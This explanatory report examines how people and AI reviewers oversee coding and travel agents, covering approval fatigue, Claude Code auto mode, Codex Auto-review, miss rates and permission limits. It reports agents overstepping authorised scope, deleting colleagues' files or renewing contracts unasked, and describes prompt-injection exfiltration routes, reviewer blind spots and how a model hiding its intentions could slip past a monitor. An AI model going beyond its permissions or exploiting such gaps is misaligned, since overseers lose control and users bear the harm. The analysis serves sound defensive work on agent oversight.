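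Harmful actions are probably much rarer in real use than in any of these studies. This matters because people's attention declines when they keep watching for something that hardly ever happens, an effect called vigilance loss. Dissanayake and colleagues saw a possible case of it within a few minutes. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task that had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one faultless task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the result is fragile, but it suggests that a single success may be enough for people to relax.

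Automation bias, by contrast, can affect even a clerk who reads every prompt. The participants who accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable were probably showing this bias. A related effect, anchoring, makes people more likely to agree with a proposal if they see it before forming their own view, as they do with every permission prompt.

Loss of skill takes longer. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". A machine takes over the routine work and leaves people to step in when it fails, but people need practice at the routine work to be able to step in. In 1995 Endsley and Kiris described a similar "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which people who no longer do a task lose track of its state and are slow to take it over. The lecturer's travel office may have this problem in a few years, if nobody there has booked a complicated trip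 by hand since the agent arrived.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) combine these findings in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* to argue that today's agents wear down the people who are supposed to control them. Two of the three had argued in 2025 that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents and that people should keep some control.

According to one paper, someone has to supervise an agent as it runs, because nobody can test in advance everything it might do and its final output often hides what went wrong. The supervisor must follow a fast, bulky stream of plans, tool calls and explanations while doing her own work, so she takes shortcuts, such as trusting output because it reads well or passes tests. The paper says that "oversight degrades the overseer", because the longer she relies on the agent, the less she practises the judgement and expertise that supervision requires.

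They add that tired supervisors could make the agent itself worse, because developers use people's reactions to train and evaluate models. If supervisors approve whatever is short and confident, training may reward agents for short, confident summaries, which are even easier to approve without thinking.

The argument is strongest on fatigue, where Anthropic's experiment and the interviews both support it. It is weaker on skill, because much of the evidence comes from older kinds of automation or from people using chatbots for tasks such as writing essays, and the paper reports no study that followed supervisors of agents over months or years. Some participants in Singapore also improved between rounds, which suggests that people can get better at checking when they learn what they missed, though this rarely happens at work. The feedback loop in training is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues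 present it as a risk and don't demonstrate it.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. This is reasonable, but another objection is that the overall result can improve even as the supervisor gets worse. Suppose an agent's rate of harmful actions falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and its supervisor's catch rate falls from 50% to 10% because there is so little to catch. The harmful actions that get through still fall from 5 to 0.9 per 1,000 actions. The concern is then the rare failures that remain, especially if they cause serious harm.

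### Fewer decisions, better placed

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) uses fieldwork at a computational biology laboratory to identify four requirements for effective oversight: knowing what the system can and can't do, seeing what it does, being able to control it, and intervening in time. A permission prompt lets the supervisor control the system and intervene in time, but it often gives the supervisor little information about the system or what it has been doing. Most proposals for improvement try to supply this information or to use the supervisor's attention more sparingly.

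The simplest remedy is to ask people for approval less often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that approval of individual actions is already showing strain, and mentions Microsoft's view that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. It also warns of attacks that aim to wear reviewers out with requests. Such attacks are harder to carry out if the agent can't ask for approval of trivial steps.

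The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment supports this advice only indirectly, because nobody compared testers who saw few prompts with testers who saw many over the same working day. Yan's study offers a more direct comparison. In a third group, an AI model approved eight harmless actions and left ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. These participants blocked 53.9% of the overreach, no better than those who decided on all 18 actions. Removing eight easy decisions therefore saved effort but didn't improve participants' judgement, at least in a session too short for fatigue to build up.

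The timing of the questions also matters. If each step of a 30-step job has a 3% chance of going wrong, only about 40% of jobs will finish without an error, and a mistake in step four can spoil the 26 steps that follow. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a model that places checks to minimise the total expected time spent on checking and redoing work. In their experiment with 48 people, placing checks this way took 13.5% less time than checking once at the end, and 39 participants preferred it. The experiment measured speed and preference on tasks where participants knew they had to repair errors, so it provides little evidence about rare, dangerous actions. It does suggest that the lecturer should look at her agent's shortlist of hotels before the agent starts negotiating.

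Reviewing the plan is the earliest such check, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that people use it. But even a perfect plan might not have prevented the wrong answer in the aquarium task, because the problem arose only later, when the agent couldn't find a price.

An agent can deal with this by listing its assumptions at the end, for example that the family doesn't live in Washington state or that a child's ticket costs a certain amount. Participants in the Microsoft studies valued such lists, and a few found errors through them. In the first study, which had no such list, only two of the 12 participants noticed that the agent treated the family as non-residents. The display in the third study also included assumptions, but participants missed 11 of 24 wrong answers. They were more willing to trust a list that looked complete, and an agent can't list an assumption it hasn't detected. The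 lecturer would find "I assumed you don't mind a shared bathroom" very useful, but it wouldn't show that everything else was in order.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose that the supervisor's employer provide breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI, and that the person who approves an action not be the one who benefits from it. They suggest that reviewers sometimes record their own answer before seeing the agent's, to prevent anchoring. Few of these measures have been tested with agents, and some users dislike being slowed down.

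The most useful of their proposals may be to plant known errors among the real requests, much as the vendor did in Anthropic's experiment. This would help the operator tell a careful reviewer from a careless one even when almost every request is harmless. But a precise estimate requires many planted errors. If a travel clerk catches five planted payments out of 20, her true catch rate could still be anywhere between about 9% and 49%. She may also resent the test, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance that managers could misuse.

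### Evidence independent of the agent's account

A more basic weakness of the new display in the Microsoft study was that its checklist came from the agent's own trace. If the trace wrongly listed a requirement as met, the checklist showed a green tick, and this clearer presentation could make the false claim more convincing.

A supervisor does better with evidence that the agent didn't write, such as the actual contents of the basket, the code that ran or the reply from a payment system. On a long task, that evidence is hard to find. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a test of whether AI models can help. The models read the record of a software project, pick out decisions that the user should verify and point to the evidence, but they don't approve or block anything.

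The test has three parts with 100 examples each. In the first, the researchers deleted requirements from a project's documentation, and the model must find what the code does that is no longer documented. In the second, they changed the code so that it still passed its existing tests but no longer did what the documentation describes. The third uses real sessions between programmers and agents, cut off just before the user objected, and the model must identify which decision deserved the user's attention. In one session, the agent's clean-up step risked deleting data that the user wanted to keep.

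Sun and colleagues also wrote software that organises the record before the model reads it. It groups each request in a session with the agent's actions and response, and keeps links to the original entries. The software follows fixed rules and uses no AI, so it can't add made-up details.

On the real sessions, the best models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 55% of cases when given the raw record and 61% when given the organised one. With raw records, the average for three of the models fell from 67% on the shortest third of sessions to 42% on the longest third, where people most need help.

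A separate test measured false alarms by mixing 50 sessions that contained a decision worth raising with 50 that didn't.

| Model | Record | Decisions correctly raised | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Raw | 90% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Organised | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | Raw | 50% | 40% |
| Kimi K3 | Organised | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | Raw | 46% | 36% |
| GLM-5.3 | Organised | 54% | 16% |

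GPT-5.6 Luna flagged nearly everything, which is little better than having no filter. GLM-5.3 with the organised record was far more selective, but it would still create a lot of work. If 10 of every 100 sessions contained such a decision, it would flag about five of them and raise 14 false alarms. A supervisor who finds that three in four alerts are false may soon treat them like permission prompts. False alarms were less of a problem on the altered code, where GLM-5.3 found 76% of the cases with a false-alarm rate of 12%.

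Sun and colleagues also connected their review software to Codex and ran five research tasks with the software on and off. In one task, a check of an outside service had passed only because the program reused a stored reply instead of contacting the service. Codex disclosed this only when the review software was on. The other four tasks had similar results, but the researchers ran each task once and adapted all five from problems already known to occur.

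No human reviewers took part, so it isn't known whether people would decide better if they were shown the evidence. The benchmark also accepts the agent's own messages as evidence, alongside the results of its tool calls. These messages may prove what the agent told the user, but a reviewer would need the tool result or the system itself to establish what happened.

The lecturer can apply this without special software. Before the trip, she can compare the dates, price and refund terms in the hotel's confirmation with what she wanted, and check her calendar herself instead of relying on the agent's report that it was updated. This takes a minute or two and would reveal a booking for the wrong week, however convincing the agent's summary was. For a non-refundable room, she needs to check these details on the payment page, before payment.

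## Can another AI do the approving?

The automated reviewer that blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment is already part of Claude Code, and OpenAI has a similar one in Codex. Both answer permission prompts that programmers used to answer. They differ in which actions they review and how much of the agent's work they have access to.

### How OpenAI's Auto-review works

By default, Codex runs in a sandbox where it can read files, edit those in certain folders and run local commands, but can't use the network. Before April 2026, users either approved each step beyond these limits or switched the limits off. Auto-review lets a second agent answer the requests. The limits stay the same, and OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the product's documentation, describes the change as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". A request goes through these steps:

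1. The agent asks to cross the sandbox's boundary, for example to use the network, edit a file elsewhere on the computer or open a new website.
2. The reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls with their results, and the proposed action. It doesn't receive the agent's private reasoning. It can look things up without changing anything, but rarely does.
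3. The reviewer allows or refuses the action and gives a reason. Under the standard policy it should refuse to send private data to untrusted destinations, search for login details, weaken security broadly or lastingly, or risk serious irreversible damage.
4. After a refusal, the agent must find a materially safer way to continue or stop and ask the user. Its instructions forbid it to pursue the same result by a workaround.
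5. Three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, end the agent's turn.

A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer checks the retry too, and can still refuse it if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal. Requests to control a desktop application through the screen always go to the user.

### Ten thousand actions

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions by agents inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stay in the sandbox and run without review. The reviewer examines the other 720, approves 713 and refuses 7. After four of the refusals the agent finds a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stops and asks the user.

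The user therefore answers 3 questions instead of 720. At 50 cents a question, the cost of interruptions falls from $360 to $1.50. The ratios depend on the work and on how the operator sets up the sandbox, so another company might see many more requests.

The illustration counts decisions without showing how many were wrong. Some of the 713 approved actions may have been harmful, and some of the seven refused ones may have been fine. The safety of the 9,280 unreviewed actions depends on what the sandbox allows, since an agent can ruin a week's work in a folder it has permission to edit.

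OpenAI tested the reviewer's judgement separately, mostly on synthetic cases, because its staff's ordinary work contains few dangerous actions.

| Type of danger | Share the reviewer refused |
|---|---|
| Overeager actions: unintended data transfers, weaker security, irreversible operations | 90.3% |
| Prompt injections meant to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data | 99.3% |
| All prompt injections tested, including deletion and tampering with data | 90.2% |
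| Hard cases from MonitoringBench, a test for systems that monitor agents | 96.1% |

Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer allowed most of the additional injections because it judged them too minor to block, and that researchers often agreed. The MonitoringBench figure is based on an easier standard than the others, because a run counts as caught if the reviewer would refuse any action in it, even if that action wasn't the harmful one.

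The reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved in March. This is good evidence that it rarely holds up requests that users would approve, but poor evidence of safety, because some of those users may have approved without reading.

### How Anthropic's auto mode works

Auto mode in Claude Code doesn't depend on a sandbox. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, divides actions into three tiers. Read-only actions, and those the user's narrower standing rules permit, run without review. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, because programmers can usually recover earlier versions. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and the creation of helper agents.

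The reviewer first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement, leaning towards blocking. If it would block the action, it reasons about the case and decides again. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, adding this second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But it also raised the share of overeager actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% is based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could be anywhere between about 9% and 30%. Those cases were all actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards, so they leave out any that nobody noticed.

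In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For instance, a user might have approved a similar action earlier without meaning to approve this one.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the reviewer to approve something. It removed the results because planted instructions would reach the reviewer through them. A separate scanner checks the results for injections and warns the agent. The drawback is that when a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent cancels a job by number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. OpenAI lets its reviewer see tool results, although Anthropic found that adding both explanations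 and tool results made its own reviewer worse at catching overeager actions.

In its current documentation, Anthropic distinguishes hard rules, which block an action even if the user wants it, from soft rules, which the user can override by describing the exact action. For example, asking the agent to tidy a code repository doesn't authorise it to overwrite the repository's history.

When the reviewer refuses an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the software switches back to manual approval, or ends the run if it has no way to ask a person. An operator can also require a person's approval for chosen actions, such as publishing code, before the reviewer considers them.

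New interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor now start in auto mode by default, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Would a person catch what the reviewer misses?

An operator might want both an AI reviewer and a person, with the person approving whatever the reviewer lets through. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers lets us estimate what the person would add, because Anthropic ran the reviewer on the same dangerous commands. It published a total for each and the number of commands that only one of them caught, so we can work out the other figures by subtraction.

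| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The reviewer alone caught 937 commands, or 89.0%. Together they would have caught 943, or 89.6%.

The person added so little partly because the testers did worse on the commands that the reviewer missed. They refused 14.6% of the commands it blocked but only 5.2% (6 of 116) of those it allowed. If their errors had been independent of the reviewer's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Perhaps those commands were less obviously dangerous. But Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used, and a few unusual ones could have produced this pattern.

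Asking one of these testers was worthwhile under the earlier rule only if the harm would cost more than about $3,700. With the reviewer in place, the person prevents only another 0.57% of harmful actions, so on the same assumptions the harm would have to cost more than about $88,000 to justify asking.

An attentive expert who caught 60% of the 116 missed commands would raise the combined rate to 95.6%. A database administrator who knows which server holds the customers' records, for example, might well notice what the testers didn't.

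The experiment also used clearly dangerous commands, which are what auto mode checks for. A booking for the wrong week isn't destructive and doesn't leak anything, so an AI reviewer with the same rules would probably allow it, while the lecturer might notice the dates at once. The person could easily be better at catching errors of this kind.

### Did auto mode make real sessions safer?

Anthropic's safety system flagged some real Claude Code sessions in May and June. Serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity.

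Selection could explain the whole difference. Suppose people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, 63 in each caused serious harm, and the safety system flagged every harmful session. If it flagged 1,000 manual sessions, 6.3% of those flagged would be harmful. If it flagged 2,625 auto-mode sessions, perhaps because longer unattended runs contain more that looks suspicious, the share would be 2.4%. Auto mode would appear more than twice as safe without preventing any harm. These counts are invented, but Anthropic doesn't publish the real ones, so nobody outside the company can rule this out.

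Users also choose the mode to suit the task. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who switches out of auto mode to work on live infrastructure, where he checks every call by hand. If many people do this, manual sessions offer more opportunities to damage a live database, which would explain the gap in severe harm better than the gap in mild harm.

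Selection could also hide part of a real benefit. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default, so auto-mode sessions may contain more actions and more chances for something to go wrong.

The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer but can't establish it. Anthropic could provide better evidence by reporting serious harm as a share of all sessions, flagged or not. It could also compare the same accounts before and after auto mode became the default in August, since many users switched then for reasons unrelated to their work. Changes in the underlying model would still make the result harder to interpret.

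### Improvement under attack

Apollo Research tested auto mode for two weeks by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about what it was protecting. For example, the reviewer can now check whether a repository is public before the agent sends code there.

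Apollo then used a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened reviewer caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. Across both sets, the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The second set was new to Anthropic, so the improvement didn't come only from learning Apollo's examples. But a reviewer can also miss fewer attacks by blocking more actions of every kind, and Anthropic doesn't report how the changes affected harmless actions. Anthropic cautions that 7% isn't the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo built the attacks to find weaknesses.

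### Why did an independent test find an 81% miss rate?

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April and report its worst result in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the exact targets, the extent of the effects or the risk was not. The tasks were routine parts of running software, such as deleting old files. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised.

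Part of the difference from Anthropic's 17% comes from actions that never reached the reviewer. Of the 253 actions, 36.8% were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without review. Among the 160 actions it did review, the reviewer missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

Differences in the requests explain much of the remaining gap between the two miss rates. Anthropic's cases came from real work, whereas Ji and colleagues made every request ambiguous on purpose. They describe this as a difference in workload and don't claim that their result contradicts Anthropic's. An operator whose staff write careful requests should expect a miss rate below 81%, but the rate could exceed 17% if staff type requests like "clear out the old stuff".

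Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested later versions in November by running the same 128 tasks on Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*).

| Product | Unauthorised actions missed | Authorised actions blocked | Missed after the request stated the limits | Authorised actions blocked after the request stated the limits |
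|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 37% | 8% | 2% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 10% | 20–26% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 31% | 20% | 2% |

The last two columns come from a second round, in which the reviewers judged the same actions again. In that round, they missed 67%, 92% and 80% without the added limits.

Claude Code's 54% is not clearly better than 70.3%, because it is based on only 24 unauthorised actions and the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 72%. The agents also proposed different actions in the two studies. More worryingly, the reviewers could hardly distinguish unauthorised actions from authorised ones. Claude Code blocked 46% of unauthorised actions and 37% of authorised ones, while Codex blocked 7% and 10%. None of the differences was statistically significant.

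The reviewers had little information to judge by. Of the 143 unauthorised actions across the three products, 132 broke rules that were in neither the request nor anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files in a certain range. The researchers' answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but nobody had told it so. It proposed deleting someone else's, and the reviewer approved. When the researchers added that limit to the request, the reviewer blocked the same action.

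Some of these "misses" are therefore failures to guess an unstated rule. A human reviewer from outside the team might have guessed no better, but the files would still be gone.

Stating the limits helped the agents even more than it helped the reviewers. When the agents repeated all 128 tasks with the limits in the request, none of the three proposed an unauthorised action. Claude Code also left the system in the correct state in 94% of tasks, up from 25%. The limits came from the answer key and were complete, which a real user's rarely are. Still, the results suggest that the lecturer would gain more from writing "refundable rooms only, and don't move meetings that other people organised" than from a better reviewer.

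### Does a stronger reviewer solve the problem?

Yang and colleagues also gave the original requests to stronger models from the same companies. Codex missed 82 of the 84 unauthorised actions, up from 77, and Qwen Code missed 26 of 35, up from 25.

When a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, became the reviewer in Claude Code, misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24. This happened only because Opus 5.5 refused to answer at the second stage, and Claude Code blocks an action if its reviewer returns no verdict. The change also raised the number of harmless actions blocked from 23 to 134 out of 224, so an operator who looked only at the miss rate would have overrated the new reviewer.

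More information helped only when the rules were clear. When reviewers using a common procedure had explicit limits but no tool results, they missed 60% of unauthorised job cancellations, because a job's number doesn't show who owns it. With the results, they missed 4%. This is a point in favour of OpenAI's design. However, Yang and colleagues didn't plant any instructions in the results, and Anthropic withholds results mainly to guard against such instructions.

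An AI reviewer may approve an action even when it recognises that the agent lacks permission. In one round with explicit limits, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them. It blocked all 46 that it rated as poorly authorised and highly risky. This fits a policy aimed at preventing serious harm, but an operator would need a stricter one to make agents leave colleagues' files alone even when the damage would be small.

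A reviewer can also know the rules but not what an action will do, because, as Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shall We Approve?*, the effects of a command may depend on code that the reviewer never reads. They tested auto mode with other companies' models as both agent and reviewer, so their figures don't describe the product that Anthropic sells. Of 682 tasks in which careless work would cause harm, 14.8% ended in harm, compared with 62.7% of 102 tasks in which the danger lay in a program that the user had asked the agent to run.

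Wu, Chen and colleagues propose first running each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and showing the reviewer what changed. If the reviewer refuses, the software restores the earlier state. When this method replaced auto mode's own check, with the same agent and reviewer model, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% on the first set and from 62.7% to 6.9% on the second. It blocked only 2% of harmless versions of the second set. The method suits files and databases inside the copy, but it can't take back an email or a payment. Most of what the lecturer's agent does would therefore need a different check.

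### Errors that the agent and reviewer share

A separate reviewer has an advantage over an agent that checks itself. Trębacz and colleagues argue that an agent under pressure to finish a task may treat a boundary as another obstacle, whereas the reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run. The separation should help most with overeager actions, such as publishing a report because an internal upload failed.

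A reviewing AI helps much less if it lacks the same fact as the agent. If the lecturer forgets to mention that the room must be refundable, a reviewer that reads her request will find nothing wrong with a non-refundable room. A reviewer from another company would have the same problem. Yang and colleagues compared nine models, and the setting that best separated authorised from unauthorised actions still missed 29% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 30% of the authorised ones.

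OpenAI doesn't present Auto-review as a guarantee. Its testers misled the reviewer in some cases, and the company doesn't expect such systems ever to become fully predictable. Trębacz and colleagues also warn against relying on Auto-review to stop a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent, or do the harm inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions.

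### What people still have to decide

Someone has to write the policy that the reviewer applies. By default, auto mode trusts only the current project and the places where its code is stored, so the operator must list any other services that the agent may send data to. The reviewer will block ordinary work if the list is too short, and may let confidential files go to the wrong place if it is too long.

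The operator also has to decide which rules its staff may relax. In auto mode, a developer's personal exception can override an organisation's soft rule, so a ban that must hold for everyone should be a hard rule or a block that applies before the reviewer is involved.

Users may not be able to read the whole policy. OpenAI publishes its standard policy and lets companies replace part of it. Anthropic lets users print the rules built into Claude Code, but warns that checks run on its own servers can use different rules.

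People keep some decisions for themselves because they prefer to make them. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the autonomous-driving company Nuro who uses auto mode for all his own code but checks the agent's reviews of colleagues' work before they go out. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people, because he doesn't want an agent speaking for him. The lecturer might feel the same about emails to the conference organisers, even if the agent never made a mistake in them.

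Finally, somebody has to check the reviewer. Vorwerck reports that about 10% of recent sessions at Gusto included a refusal and treats this as evidence that the reviewer is useful, but a refused action may have been harmless. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 actions are harmful and that the reviewer has Anthropic's error rates from March, missing 17% of harmful actions and blocking 0.4% of harmless ones. It would refuse about 8 harmful actions and 40 harmless ones, so five out of six refusals would be mistaken. Most would require only a retry, and the operator could read them to find where the policy is too strict.

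Checking the refusals would not help the operator find the two harmful actions that got through. Those would be among the roughly 9,950 approvals, and a random sample of 500 would have only about a one-in-ten chance of including either. The operator would do better to check every approval for a few consequential kinds of action, such as payments and permanent deletions, and to test the reviewer regularly with requests the operator knows are harmful.

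## Which limits and stopping mechanisms work without constant attention?

A spending limit on the lecturer's card works even when nobody is awake to supervise the agent. Limits like this are the best protection against mistakes that happen too fast or too rarely for a person to catch.

### Enforced limits and written instructions

A model told "Don't spend more than €600" will usually comply, but it may lose the instruction when the software condenses a long conversation, or follow a planted instruction instead. A card limit still works in both cases because the bank checks each charge against the limit, and nothing written on a hotel's web page can change the result.

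OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) separates enforced controls from advisory checks, such as an AI model that reviews actions. It warns against relying only on advisory checks to prevent effects that must never occur automatically, and recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. For purchases, this means a check by the bank or card company rather than a blocked button like the one ChatGPT Atlas got around.

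Some limits are hard to enforce, though. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent that processes invoices notices that a software subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that work can continue. The payment system would allow this because the supplier and the amount are both permitted, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. The company could require approval for every new commitment if it thought in advance to distinguish commitments from payments. For cases it didn't anticipate, it still depends on instructions and the agent's judgement.

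An agent must also be unable to change the limits enforced on it. If it can edit the file that lists its permissions, the file restricts it no more than an instruction would. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance issued jointly with other countries' cyber agencies, recommends prohibiting agents from changing their own privileges.

### What each limit prevents and costs

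| Limit | What it prevents | What it doesn't prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Damage to files, accounts and networks outside it | Damage inside it, or through any connection left open | Some jobs fail or need an exception |
| List of permitted sites | Visits to unknown sites | Planted text on a permitted site, such as a guest review | The agent may miss a better hotel |
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | Access to other systems, and any access after they expire | Misuse of the permitted system before then | Someone has to set up and renew access |
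| Spending cap | Losses above the cap | A wrong purchase below it | Larger legitimate purchases have to wait |
| Drafts instead of sent messages | Messages that nobody has read | Mistakes the reader misses | Replies wait for the user |
| Trial run | Mistakes that appear in the trial | Mistakes that appear only with real data | Time, and a realistic copy of the data |
| Backups and undo | Permanent loss of data | Leaks, sent messages and many payments | Storage, and delays before deletion is final |

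A slightly looser sandbox that people keep using may protect them better than a strict one that they bypass. In Krebs on Security (2026), the technology editor James Wilson recommends running personal agents in a virtual machine on an isolated network, with strict rules on incoming and outgoing traffic. He thinks many people skip this and install the agent directly on their laptops. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had let the agent run any command beginning with "python" outside its sandbox. Because Python is a general programming language, this exception allows almost anything.

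Credentials matter more for the lecturer, because her agent's bookings and emails take effect on other people's computers. OpenAI recommends short-lived credentials that cover one task and one resource, unlike the account-wide token in the PocketOS accident, and keeping longer-lived passwords out of the model's prompt. If her agent's credential can only add calendar entries and expires after 30 minutes, the agent can't use it to empty her mailbox, and a thief can't use it next week.

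A spending cap needs to cover total spending. A limit of €600 per payment allows ten payments totalling €6,000, and a monthly cap of €600 allows €7,200 a year. A single-use card with a €600 limit, issued for one trip, limits the loss to €600.

Drafts protect the user only if the agent has no permission to send. Similarly, backups are useful only if the agent can't reach them, and at PocketOS it could.

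Trial runs can give false reassurance when the real task is larger or messier than the trial. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends starting with restricted access and expanding it in stages, which at least limits the harm if the trial was misleading.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Prompt injection calls for another kind of limit, because an attacker can misuse permissions the agent needs. Two well-known rules restrict which permissions an agent can have at the same time.

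Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker who plants an instruction in the untrusted content can get the agent to collect private data and send it to them. Removing any one of the three prevents this theft. External communication is the easiest to overlook, since an agent can send data to a website just by loading an image from it.

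Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published in October of that year, builds on this idea. It recommends that an agent have no more than two of the following properties within one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy input.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, for example by deleting a file or making a booking. If a task needs all three properties and the agent can't start a new session with an empty prompt, Meta considers it unsafe for the agent to work autonomously. The agent then needs supervision through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

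In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the addition of state changes because the trifecta covers only data theft and misses other harms, such as an agent deleting files on a web page's instructions. He later objected, posting online as simonw, that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as "safe". An agent without private data can still read a malicious page and cause harm, for instance by making false reservations. He noted that adding an exception would make the rule less simple.

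Neither rule protects against the agent's own mistakes, as Meta acknowledges about its rule. An agent that reads only trusted files can still delete the wrong ones. Separating sessions can also fail if the agent keeps a memory between them. It might save a planted instruction while browsing and read it the next day, when it has access to the mailbox.

A more serious weakness is that the Rule of Two relies on a human reviewer to supervise the most dangerous combination, and the reviewer may well miss the attack. Meta itself mentions the risk that a user will confirm a warning blindly.

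The main advantage of both rules is that nobody has to detect an attack. Willison cites *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by 14 researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, and bypassed most of them more than 90% of the time. Models now resist injection much better, and Meta intended its rule to apply only until detection became reliable. An operator can reasonably relax the rule where a successful attack would do little harm. Relaxing it for an agent that can read a mailbox is unwise, because one successful attack could expose years of correspondence.

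The lecturer's agent has all three properties, because it reads hotel pages, can open her mailbox and can pay. Meta describes a similar travel assistant that asks a person to confirm any action, such as a reservation or deposit. The assistant opens only web addresses from trusted sources and none that it has composed itself, since those could contain private data.

The university could also divide the work between two sessions. One would read the organisers' email but be unable to send messages or browse. The other would compare hotels in a browser without access to any of her accounts. The software would pass only the city, dates and maximum price from the first session to the second, in fixed fields, because a free-text summary could carry a planted instruction.

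### Pause, takeover and escalation

When a limit blocks something the task needs, the agent has to involve a person. A pause stops the agent between two actions, but events outside the agent continue. A hotel's offer may expire, and a payment the agent has already submitted will still go through.

A takeover lets the lecturer enter passwords and card numbers herself, so the agent doesn't need to have access to them. The software should stop taking screenshots while she types and hide the card number afterwards. The agent should look at the page again before continuing, because she may have changed something.

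Escalation sends a question to someone who may not be watching. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* describes two versions in Amazon's agent platform. With user confirmation, the agent pauses while the application shows a person the proposed function and its values to approve or reject. With return of control, the application receives the whole proposed action and can check, change or reject it. Travel software, for example, could then correct a wrong date itself instead of making the agent start again.

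In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for building agents, an agent that controls a computer can email a reviewer named in the settings when it needs confirmation or more information. The reviewer replies "Yes" or "No". If nobody answers before the timeout, the run stops.

The email identifies the agent and the tool, gives the deadline and links to a record of the activity. Microsoft tells reviewers to check that record before responding, but they can answer from the email without opening the link. While the feature is in preview, only the person who made the tool receives the requests, so if that person is away for a week, every run that needs an answer could stop.

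The feature also depends on the agent detecting when it needs help. An agent that has confidently misread the dates won't ask about them. AWS recommends fixed rules for deciding which actions need approval, because untrusted content that misleads an agent could also cause a model to classify the action as low-risk. A rule that every payment needs approval applies whether or not the agent asks for help.

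### What should happen when nobody answers?

AWS suggests passing an unanswered request to a second reviewer or a manager, or falling back on a safe default. The default is usually to block the action, which IMDA also recommends. Blocking is clearly right for permanent deletion, because waiting until morning rarely does much harm, but it is less clearly right in the hotel example.

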